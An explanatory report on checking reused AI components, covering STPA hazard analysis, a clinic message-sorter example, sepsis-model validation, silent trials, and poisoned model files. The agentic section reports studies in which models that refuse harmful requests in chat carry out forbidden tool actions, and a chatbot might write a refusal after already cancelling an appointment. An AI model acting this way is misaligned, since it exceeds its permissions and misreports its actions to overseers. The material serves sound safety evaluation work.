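The car industry's method is also less complete when the part is a trained model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) warned that machine learning can create hazards without any component malfunctioning, and recommended that the standard widen its definition of a hazard. With ordinary software, the supplier can write down what each part should do. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a trained component's specification is its training examples, which never cover every case. A developer has to assume that the examples vary in all the ways that matter, and nobody can check this before deployment. The integrator should therefore expect its list of hazards to be incomplete and keep adding to it once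 the system is running.

### How to carry out an STPA

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find which of the listed false assumptions could lead to injury. Leveson and John Thomas developed the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, whether or not any part broke.

The analysts start with losses. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines a loss as a violation of something a stakeholder values. Losses include death and injury, as well as loss of privacy, money or time. The analysts therefore have to list everyone the system affects, including people who never use it.

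Analysts then identify hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions outside the system. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a construction company repairing a roof. The loss to prevent is a worker's death, and the hazard is an open edge that workers could fall from. The company can put a fence around the roof it is repairing but not around the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof is outside the system boundary. Analysts should draw the boundary around what they, or people they can instruct, can change.

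The next step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It acts on a process, gets feedback from it, and chooses its actions using a model of the process. This model can be in a nurse's head or in software, and many accidents happen when it doesn't match reality. To draw the diagram, the analysts have to settle questions that people often leave vague. For example, if doctors may ignore an alarm, they control how the hospital uses it, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the alarm system partly controls the doctors.

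Missing feedback can make an identical component fail in one place and work in another. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the same pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the slight dip that an aircraft, like a car, makes as it comes to a stop, so pilots pressed the brakes harder and for longer. Adding the missing movement to the software was a better solution than fitting stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

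The analysts then take each arrow in the diagram that represents an action and ask how that action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies to a robot that assists with breast screening:

- The controller doesn't take an action that is necessary.
- It takes an action that it should not take.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
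- It stops too soon or carries on for too long.

A complete entry lists the controller, the action, which of the four problems applies, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances matter most for reuse because they are what differs between systems.

Finally, the analysts work out causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen, for example because of a wrong belief, missing feedback, a bad rule or a broken part. They then turn each scenario into a testable requirement.

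### The bank and the clinic

The bank wants to avoid customers losing money or missing legal deadlines. Its main hazard is that an urgent complaint goes unanswered until it is too late to repair the damage. The clinic wants to avoid death or lasting injury, loss of patients' privacy and wasted nursing time. Its main hazard is that a patient who needs care within hours has sent a message that no nurse has read.

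In both places, the sorter's only action is to flag a message. This is what the four questions produce:

| Unsafe action | At the bank | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter doesn't flag an urgent message | A clerk finds it by the next working day, and the bank refunds the customer | The message waits up to four days, which may be too late to treat the patient |
| It flags a message that isn't urgent | Someone wastes a few minutes | A nurse reads it first, so the unflagged messages wait longer |
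| The flag comes at the wrong time | A one-hour delay can matter if a legal deadline expires that afternoon | A flag on Friday evening goes unseen until Monday |
| The flag ends too soon, because it clears when anyone opens the message | The clerk who opens the message also answers it | A receptionist opens it to check an appointment, and the nurse never sees the flag |

Only the top two rows concern the model's accuracy, which is all that the firm's test measured. At the clinic, if the firm makes the model more sensitive so that it misses fewer patients, the model will also produce more false alarms, and the patients it does miss will wait longer. The bottom row describes a feature that worked well at the bank for years because one person did both jobs.

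Suppose the clinic gets 20 urgent messages a week and the sorter catches 95% of them, as advertised. It misses one patient a week, or 52 a year, and some of them wait for days. To miss only one a year, the sorter would have to catch about 99.9%. The clinic could instead require a nurse to read every message on the day it arrives. The sorter would miss as many patients as before, but they would wait hours instead of days.

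Several causal scenarios could explain a missed message. The model learned from bank complaints and may not recognise the urgency in an apologetic patient's message. The nurse has read that the sorter catches 95 out of 100 and so assumes that the unflagged messages can wait. When a nurse does find an urgent message among them, the software has no button for reporting it, so neither the clinic nor the firm learns how often this happens.

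These scenarios lead to requirements. A nurse must read every message before the clinic closes, and only a nurse may clear a flag. Outside opening hours, the message page must show an emergency number before anyone can write. The nurse must be able to report a missed message in a few seconds. The clinic can test all of these requirements by sending itself invented messages, including one on a Friday evening. For most of these tests, it doesn't need the firm's permission or any access to the model.

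### Links between the systems

The clinic's analysis of its own system, and any similar analysis by the bank, would not cover how the two systems affect each other. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can uncover, but analysts have to put both systems on the same diagram. It is easiest to analyse each system separately, as above, and then draw every link between them.

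The firm that runs the service is one link between the bank and the clinic. Suppose its model gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5. The bank objects to false alarms, so the firm raises the threshold to 0.7. A few more complaints at the bank now wait until the next day, which the bank knowingly accepts, but a few more patients at the clinic wait for days, and nobody there knows that anything has changed. In STPA terms, the bank has become a controller of the clinic's inbox. The analysts can ask the same four questions about the firm's action. One answer is that raising the threshold is unsafe when a customer leaves unflagged messages unread for days, because it leads to the clinic's main hazard.

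Data can also link the systems. If the firm retrains the model on its customers' corrections, and most of those corrections come from the bank, the model will move further towards the bank's idea of urgency. The systems are also linked by shared computing capacity, so a fraud scare that sends thousands of people to the bank's complaints page in one morning could slow down the service for everybody.

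The benefits office runs its own copy of the model, so changes to the service don't affect it, but some of its claimants are also the clinic's patients. For example, the office might ask a claimant for a doctor's statement within seven days. The claimant forwards the request to the clinic, where the sorter correctly leaves it unflagged because nobody's health is in danger. A nurse reads it on the fourth day and a doctor signs the statement on the eighth, so the claimant loses a month's benefits. Both systems worked as intended, and the harm came from how they interact. The clinic can fix this by adding "a deadline set by another organisation" to its definition of urgent.

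The analysts should also note links that are needed but missing. If the clinic discovers that the model ignores apologetic messages, the benefits office needs to know because its claimants also write politely, but no arrow connects the two.

### What happened when researchers applied STPA to AI

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three different systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian program that adjusts insulin doses automatically, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system. The basic steps worked with few changes, but the researchers had to consider a wider range of losses than engineers usually do, such as loss of creativity and diversity for the artists. They used published lists of AI harms to find these losses. They also found it hard to draw a boundary around a model,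 because developers choose its design and training data but don't control what it learns.

The unsafe actions fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor decisions by designers or users, and failures of communication. Missing feedback between teams was a cause in all three cases. Developers often train models on data that another group collected earlier for its own reasons, and the two groups have no way to tell each other about problems. So an STPA can find a hazard of reuse even when the analysts weren't looking for one. The lead author carried out the analyses, experts checked them, and four people tried an early version of the resulting guide. This shows that people can apply the method to AI, but not that systems analysed this way have fewer accidents.

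More recent work applies STPA to systems built on general-purpose models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people involved. In its example, a user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the assistant moves a work meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. This happens even though the calendar, the email program and the scheduling all work correctly. The researchers list what each person values, use that to identify possible losses, and then write rules for separate software to enforce, such as keeping private details out of emails unless the user agrees. In a mathematical model of the assistant, an automatic search quickly found ways to leak private data without the rules, but found none with them. The researchers haven't yet built this for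 a real assistant.

Doshi and colleagues consider only assistants with one task because they think it is too hard to state precise safety requirements for an assistant that can do anything. This supports Dobbe's point about flexibility. It also suggests that developers could reuse a general-purpose model by analysing the narrow task it will do and enforcing the limits of that task outside the model.

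Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA and two related methods to a typical leading AI company that uses its own models to write code. They identify one hazard in which the safeguards no longer match what the current model can do. This could happen to any integrator whose supplier improves a model. They also find that slow monitoring can make a sound safeguard useless, as with the clinic's Friday flag. In the companies' public documents, they found someone with authority to expand a model's use before an audit but no one with matching authority to reduce it. Such a person may exist inside the companies, but testing the model alone would not lead anyone to check.

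These researchers acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. An STPA therefore records its analysts' judgement, which others can check, and the clinic should show its diagram to a nurse and a receptionist before relying on it.

Cost is the other difficulty. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. They invented the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and argues that cost is what limits its use. Both could be right, since STPA could cost less than older methods and still cost more than a clinic can pay. A small organisation can save effort by analysing only the actions of the AI component and of the people around it, as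 in the clinic's table.

Language models can also speed up the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to suggest possible unsafe actions and causal scenarios to human engineers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents such a tool and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include sending out a report that still contains known errors and losing track of which model version produced which result. An organisation that uses a chatbot for its hazard analysis should find out which model the chatbot runs on, because it may be the model under analysis, as it would be if the clinic used a chatbot that runs on G.

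### Why testing the parts separately misses problems

An AI product usually contains several components from different companies, and their effects build up as information passes through them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this a cascade and gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. Another model writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report about an employee who was only having a bad day, and it would be hard to say which component was wrong.

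Neumann and Singh distinguish two kinds of cascade. In a component cascade, the effects of technical parts combine, as when one part adds information, another filters it and another changes the format. In a stakeholder cascade, different organisations control those parts and each sees only its own. Suppose the company that runs the clinic's message page shortens each message to its first 200 characters before sending it to the sorter. The page passes its test because it shortens messages correctly, and the sorter passes a separate test that uses complete messages. But the sorter will never flag a message from a patient who spends the first 200 characters apologising, and no organisation knows both that the page shortens messages and that the sorter was tested on complete ones.

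Neumann and Singh argue that audits of language models tend to miss this because they test either one part, such as the model or a safety filter added to it, while everything else stays fixed, or the finished product from the outside. An outside test might reveal that the clinic's system misses apologetic patients, but not why, and the clinic would probably blame the model. The auditors might also never think of trying a long apology. The paper relies on argument and invented examples, so it doesn't show how often cascades cause harm, and it offers directions for research more than a finished method.

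A control diagram covering all the suppliers would help, because someone would have to draw the arrow from the message page to the sorter and ask what passes along it. The clinic can also send test messages through the whole chain and compare what the patient wrote with what the sorter received. Shared components make this harder. A cascade runs down one product's supply chain, but the bank's request for a higher threshold came from outside the clinic's chain.

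### Can a model be safe by itself?

If safety belongs to whole systems, it's unclear what AI companies mean when they call a model safe. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that people can state safety requirements only for a system with a particular use, and then derive the model's requirements from those. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so its requirements can't be derived this way. He recommends simpler, specialised software for many safety-critical jobs.

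Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, reach a similar view from certifying critical software. They distinguish "safe use of AI" from "safe AI" and observe that engineers drift towards "safe AI" as AI takes over more of a system. They think that training cannot make an opaque model trustworthy enough, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted part and check its outputs from outside. When the check also needs AI, they want a different kind of AI from the one being checked, which is hard to arrange if most products run on a few shared models.

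The strongest case for working on the model itself concerns dangerous knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that some harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, come from what an AI system can do rather than from its failures. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the results of removing text about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from language models' training data. The resulting models did poorly on questions chosen as a stand-in for knowledge about biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments).

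When a supplier shares a model's weights, its filters and monitoring aren't included. Someone who wants to use the model to make a weapon won't analyse the hazards or add safeguards. Once the weights are published, the model's contents may be the only thing the supplier has been able to control.

The result covers only one type of danger and measures it indirectly, and a determined attacker could train the model for longer. A filtered model with access to a search engine could also look up some of the knowledge left out of its training data. A vaccine laboratory that uses the filtered model also goes without that knowledge.

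Both sides therefore have some evidence. The system safety side can cite well-documented accidents in which parts met their specifications, and no property of the sorter could make up for a message that waits four days. The other side can cite an experiment in which a change to the model reduced a danger that would otherwise be present in nearly every system that uses it. The experiment does not prove that any of those systems is safe, and Dobbe could accept it without giving up his argument. *AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle position. It separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it, and proposes safeguards for both.

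When deciding about reuse, it helps to ask whether an output would be dangerous in almost any system. Instructions for making a pathogen would be, so the supplier should deal with them in the model. An unflagged message that is harmless at the bank could be fatal at the clinic, and only the clinic can fix that.

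## Testing the component again in its new setting

The hazard analysis tells the clinic which failures to look for, but not how often they happen. To find that out, the clinic has to test the sorter again. Five things can change when a component moves, and each calls for its own test:

| What changes | Example at the clinic | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Patients apologise before they describe a symptom | Run the component on local cases and compare groups |
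| How often cases occur | Far fewer messages are urgent than at the bank | Count local cases and recalculate the share of alarms that are right |
| What the label means | "Urgent" means danger to health | Have local experts label cases, then compare the output with their labels |
| The user's role | A nurse decides what to read first | Run a trial with the nurses |
| The tools attached | The website chatbot gets permission to change appointments | Record what it does in a copy of the system with invented patients |

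The clinic can do most of this before the sorter affects a single patient.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that in daily use the sorter has 90% sensitivity, a little below the advertised 95%, and 95% specificity. Suppose also that 20% of the bank's live complaints are urgent, a larger share than in the firm's test, but only 1% of the clinic's messages. For 10,000 messages, the results are:

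| | Bank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 2,000 | 100 |
| Urgent messages flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Urgent messages missed | 200 | 10 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 15% |

If p is the share of messages that are urgent, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The sorter is equally accurate in both places, but at the clinic only 100 messages are urgent, and any of the other 9,900 could set off a false alarm. Its specificity would have to be about 99.8% for 82% of its alarms there to be correct.

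The clinic gets about 2,000 messages a week, 20 of them urgent, so 10,000 messages take about five weeks to arrive. Its nurses would see about 23 flags each working day, of which three or four would be for urgent messages. After a month of mostly false alarms, a busy nurse may well stop responding to flags quickly.

The flags are still useful. A flagged message is 15 times as likely to be urgent as the average message, and only about one in 940 unflagged messages is urgent, compared with one in 39 at the bank. The sorter helps a nurse who reads flagged messages first and the rest by closing time, but not a clinic that treats unflagged messages as safe to leave for four days.

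This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the sorter moves to the clinic. They may change because the model learned from bank customers, so the clinic has to measure them too.

### Checking the label as well as the model

A test compares a model's output with a label that somebody chose. If the label doesn't represent what matters in the new setting, a high score is weak evidence that the model is safe there.

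The best-documented example is the American health-cost model that Kroll and colleagues discuss. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyses its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra care. The model predicted cost well for both groups, so anyone who tested it against cost would have approved it. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 in a year and White patients $34,059.

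The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients'. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

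Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label the models learned to predict. None of the models used race as an input, and all of them predicted each outcome reasonably well. But the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model was trained to predict cost and 26.7% Black when it was trained to predict flare-ups of chronic illness.

The original model's maker confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Choosing a label remains a problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (September 2026) argues that cost would still pass conventional validity tests as a reliable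 measure.

The clinic should therefore write down what it means by "urgent", for example "needs care within hours". Two nurses can then separately label the same few hundred messages without seeing the sorter's scores. If they often disagree, the clinic needs a better definition before it can test the sorter. It should also look up what happened to some of the patients, because nurses can misjudge messages too.

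### The same sepsis model in different hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the medical-records company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

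Wong and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. The model raised an alarm in 18% of hospital stays, and 12% of those alarms were right. It caught a third of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

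The results differ from Epic's partly because Epic defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considers its definition, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not what matters to patients. Later studies of the same model elsewhere produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that had read only one of these studies could have badly misjudged how well the model would work there.

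Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time its performance carried over to new settings. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

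It is harder to say what made the difference. All four health systems had first fine-tuned the new version on their own past patients. Epic had also switched to a different type of model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, and the researchers used that definition to judge it. Local tuning and a better label probably both helped, but the study can't separate their effects, and none of the health systems tried the new version without tuning it.

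Even after tuning, the four health systems got different results. The researchers set the alarm in each so that it would catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
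| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. AUC doesn't reflect how common a condition is, so a buyer can't use it to predict the number of false alarms.

Local routines also affected how well the model worked. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can get one. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour, before they had a usable score, so changing the threshold would not have helped them.

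Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University Hospital put into routine use, is another encouraging case. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in a different health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls the model's performance across health systems strong but says such results are still uncommon.

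The 2021 findings no longer apply to hospitals that have changed versions. But Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### A local sample, then a silent trial

The clinic can start with messages it already has. It can use a random sample of 1,000 to estimate how often urgent messages arrive and how often the sorter raises a false alarm. That sample would contain only about ten urgent messages, too few to estimate sensitivity well, so the clinic should add all the messages from the past year that it knows were urgent, perhaps from nurses' notes and records of emergency visits. It has to analyze the two groups separately, since mixing them would make urgent messages look far more common than they are.

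Old messages may differ from live ones, so the next step is a silent trial. The component processes real cases as they arrive, while the staff work as usual without seeing its output. Afterwards, the testers compare the output with what happened.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how retesting their model exposed an unexpected fault. The model, built in Toronto, uses ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys to predict which have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset, but fell to 0.50 in a silent trial from August to December 2020. In the trial, the model classified every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

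The team first suspected a change in the patients, since babies in the trial were younger and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Adding age and side to the model's inputs raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be a change in image format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91 to 0.92.

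A doctor looking at the images would probably not have suspected the format, and a test on old files could not have revealed the fault. The clinic could run into a similar problem if its message page changed accented letters, so its silent trial should use the same page, software and connections as the finished product.

The clinic can also use the trial to choose its threshold. Suppose that flagging scores above 0.5 catches 90 of 100 urgent messages and raises 495 false alarms in five weeks. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches 97 but raises 1,485 false alarms. That is about 140 more false alarms for each additional urgent message caught, and the number of flags rises from 23 to 63 a day. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are working and how soon they read the other messages, which the software firm can't know. After choosing a threshold, the clinic should check it on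 a fresh batch of messages, because a threshold usually looks better on the messages used to choose it than on new ones.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital trial in which British radiologists did something similar. They had AI examine chest X-rays without showing its findings to anyone treating the patients, then used the results to choose the AI's settings.

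Silent trials have no agreed length or method. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers hospital models that predict when patients will get worse, the trials lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Almost all the studies reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the output against what was true of the patients on site. An integrator who hears that a product passed a silent trial should ask how the testers determined the right answers.

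### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the sorter finds all of the first 100 urgent messages in its trial. It would be wrong to conclude that it never misses one. If it misses a proportion p of urgent messages, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

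If a trial of n urgent messages has no misses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 messages, the limit is about 3%. The clinic gets 1,040 urgent messages a year, so it could still miss about 31 of them. If the trial had included one miss, the limit would be about 4.7/n.

To support a miss rate of 0.1%, or about one patient a year, the sorter would have to handle about 3,000 urgent messages without missing any. That many would take almost three years to arrive, so testing can't replace the nurse's daily reading of every message.

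The rule also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble future cases. Three hundred messages from 30 patients, or 300 invented by one employee, provide less evidence than one message from each of 300 patients. The count must start again if the supplier changes the model. Tests on ordinary cases may never reveal a hidden fault that only unusual inputs trigger.

Results for small groups need particular care. Kwong and colleagues checked their final model by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found a sensitivity above 90% in every group where they could measure it. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but the second trial contained only six observations of blocked kidneys in girls. The rule of three is too rough for so few observations, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 39% for the miss rate. The paper's range for girls, 100% to 100%, is therefore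 far too narrow.

Testing again is often needed because of small groups, such as patients who write in a second language. The clinic should report the number of urgent messages from each group next to that group's result, and collect more messages where the number is small. It could also pool its messages with those of similar clinics. This would provide evidence years sooner, but it makes sense only if those clinics define urgency the same way and receive similar messages.

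### When the model can act

Suppose the marketing agency offers to let the clinic's website chatbot look up and change appointments. The chatbot probably uses G, which has learned to refuse harmful requests. But most of this training and testing concerns written answers, and several recent studies have found that models are less likely to refuse when they can take actions.

Kumar and colleagues reported this for leading models in 2025, and *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found it in every leading model tested. The problem is therefore probably not limited to small or old models, though the differences between models may change with each release.

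Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave each of five open models 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available, such as one for retrieving a patient's record. A program checked whether the model had done something forbidden. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action when it had tools, and the largest model was not the safest.

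The best result, 10%, was partly misleading. That model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe. It also used tools less often than the other models for harmless requests. An integrator should count how often the model does its normal job as well as how often it does something forbidden, because a model that does very little will look safe.

The developer's instructions to the model also affected the rate. Safety reminders cut it from 25% to 3% in one model, but only from 63% to 39% in another. When the instructions encouraged tool use, one model's rate rose from 25% to 49%. Since integrators usually write these instructions, a supplier's test may not apply to the finished product. The comparison isn't perfect, because the requests with tools were also worded differently.

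Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these influences in eight open models. The models refused fewer harmful requests when directly instructed to act than in ordinary chat, with refusal rates falling by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. One model's rate fell from 94% to 10%. Telling the models that they were agents had no consistent effect, but showing them the tools reduced refusals in all eight, even when the researchers asked for a conversational reply. The tools themselves therefore seem to account for much of the change.

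More training sometimes helps. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that in three models, training on written refusals lowered the share of harmful requests that reached a tool by 19.6 to 61.5 percentage points. These models still used tools for nearly all harmless requests. The training didn't work equally well on every model, and the study was a small pilot, so an integrator can't rely on the method without testing it.

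The clinic should give the chatbot the same tools and instructions as the real product, but connect it to a copy of the appointment system that contains invented patients. It should record what the chatbot does as well as what it writes, because the chatbot could write a refusal after it has already cancelled someone's appointment.

### Testing with the people who will use it

A silent trial can't show how people respond to a component, because they never see its output. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) separates tests of what a system can do from tests of how people interact with it and how it affects society. It calls tests of capability "critical, but insufficient".

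A randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026) supports this. They asked 1,298 members of the public to decide what to do in ten invented medical situations. Some had help from one of three language models, and a control group did not. The models performed strongly on their own. But *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, later revised) reports that people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions. People and models didn't exchange all the information they needed, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions.

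Having professionals use the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 doctors, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. Both studies used test cases, and people may act differently when they or their patients are really ill. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, but confirming that would require a new trial with users.

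An organisation also cannot assume that its staff will correct a component's mistakes. In the study of the health-cost model, doctors could consider patients' records before enrolling them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias.

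The clinic could run its own 20-week trial, showing the flags in ten randomly chosen weeks and hiding them in the other ten. The main result would be how long an urgent message waits before a nurse reads it. The clinic should calculate this separately for the urgent messages that the sorter misses, because they will wait longer if nurses come to trust the flags too much. Throughout the trial, a nurse would still read every message before closing time. The staff should agree beforehand on what would end the trial early, such as an urgent message left overnight, and on who can switch off the sorter.

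At 20 urgent messages a week, this would give about 400 to compare. That is probably enough to detect a change of several hours in the usual waiting time, but too few to find out whether the sorter saves lives. Even the study of Epic's new version, which covered 227,091 visits, wasn't designed to measure deaths.

A small clinic may find 20 weeks of testing too expensive. It could ask the software firm to organise a trial across several clinics, then run its own silent trial for a few weeks to check that its messages are similar to those in the larger trial. The benefits office would need a separate trial with its own staff and letters, including letters in the languages its claimants use.

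## Checking for faults passed on by shared models and datasets

Tests in a new setting can miss inherited faults, which are defects that pass from a model or dataset to whatever people build from it. An inherited fault can be harmful code in the model's file, behaviour someone planted through the training data, a bias that later training didn't remove, or a trait one model passes to another through the text it generates. A check that finds one of these usually misses the others, so an integrator needs several checks.

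### Harmful code in model files

Pickle, a Python file format used for some downloadable models, can hold instructions for rebuilding a model as well as its weights. The program that loads the file carries out these instructions, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF hold only data. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026. They found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

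In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar reported how far unsafe models spread. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged, mostly because loading or running them could execute hidden code. They then searched for these models in public code, software packages and applications, and among the models that other models were built from.

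| What they found | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models that appear in code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Projects that refer to a flagged model | 5,040 |
| References in those projects' code | 21,313 |
| Software packages from projects that refer to one | 185 |
| Applications on Hugging Face that refer to one | 1,239 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Fine-tuned models that the database also flags | 43 |

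The last row probably understates how often the weakness is passed on. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four had moved to safetensors, and nobody had scanned most of the rest. Still, harmful code doesn't survive adaptation the way a bias does. It runs when a developer loads the parent model to fine-tune it, but saving the new weights in a data-only format leaves the code out.

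Nguyen and colleagues also studied how programs load these models. All but one of the 554 loading steps they analysed met the conditions for the weakness the database had flagged. Of the 533 that involved unsafe file formats, 272 used commands with no built-in safeguard, and 261 left out or switched off an available safeguard. None of the recurring patterns in the code included a check of the file's origin or hash.

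A flagged model may still be harmless. The flagged model that developers refer to most often is a test file from Hugging Face. The one with the most fine-tuned descendants is the image model YOLO11, with 100 of the 419. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that three scanners had marked as dangerous and found it harmless. The counts therefore show how widely a dangerous file could spread, but not how many people have loaded one. They also leave out private code.

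### What file scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a Pickle file without loading it and look for the names of risky functions. But harmless models sometimes need the same functions. Qin and colleagues compared three widely used scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
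|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

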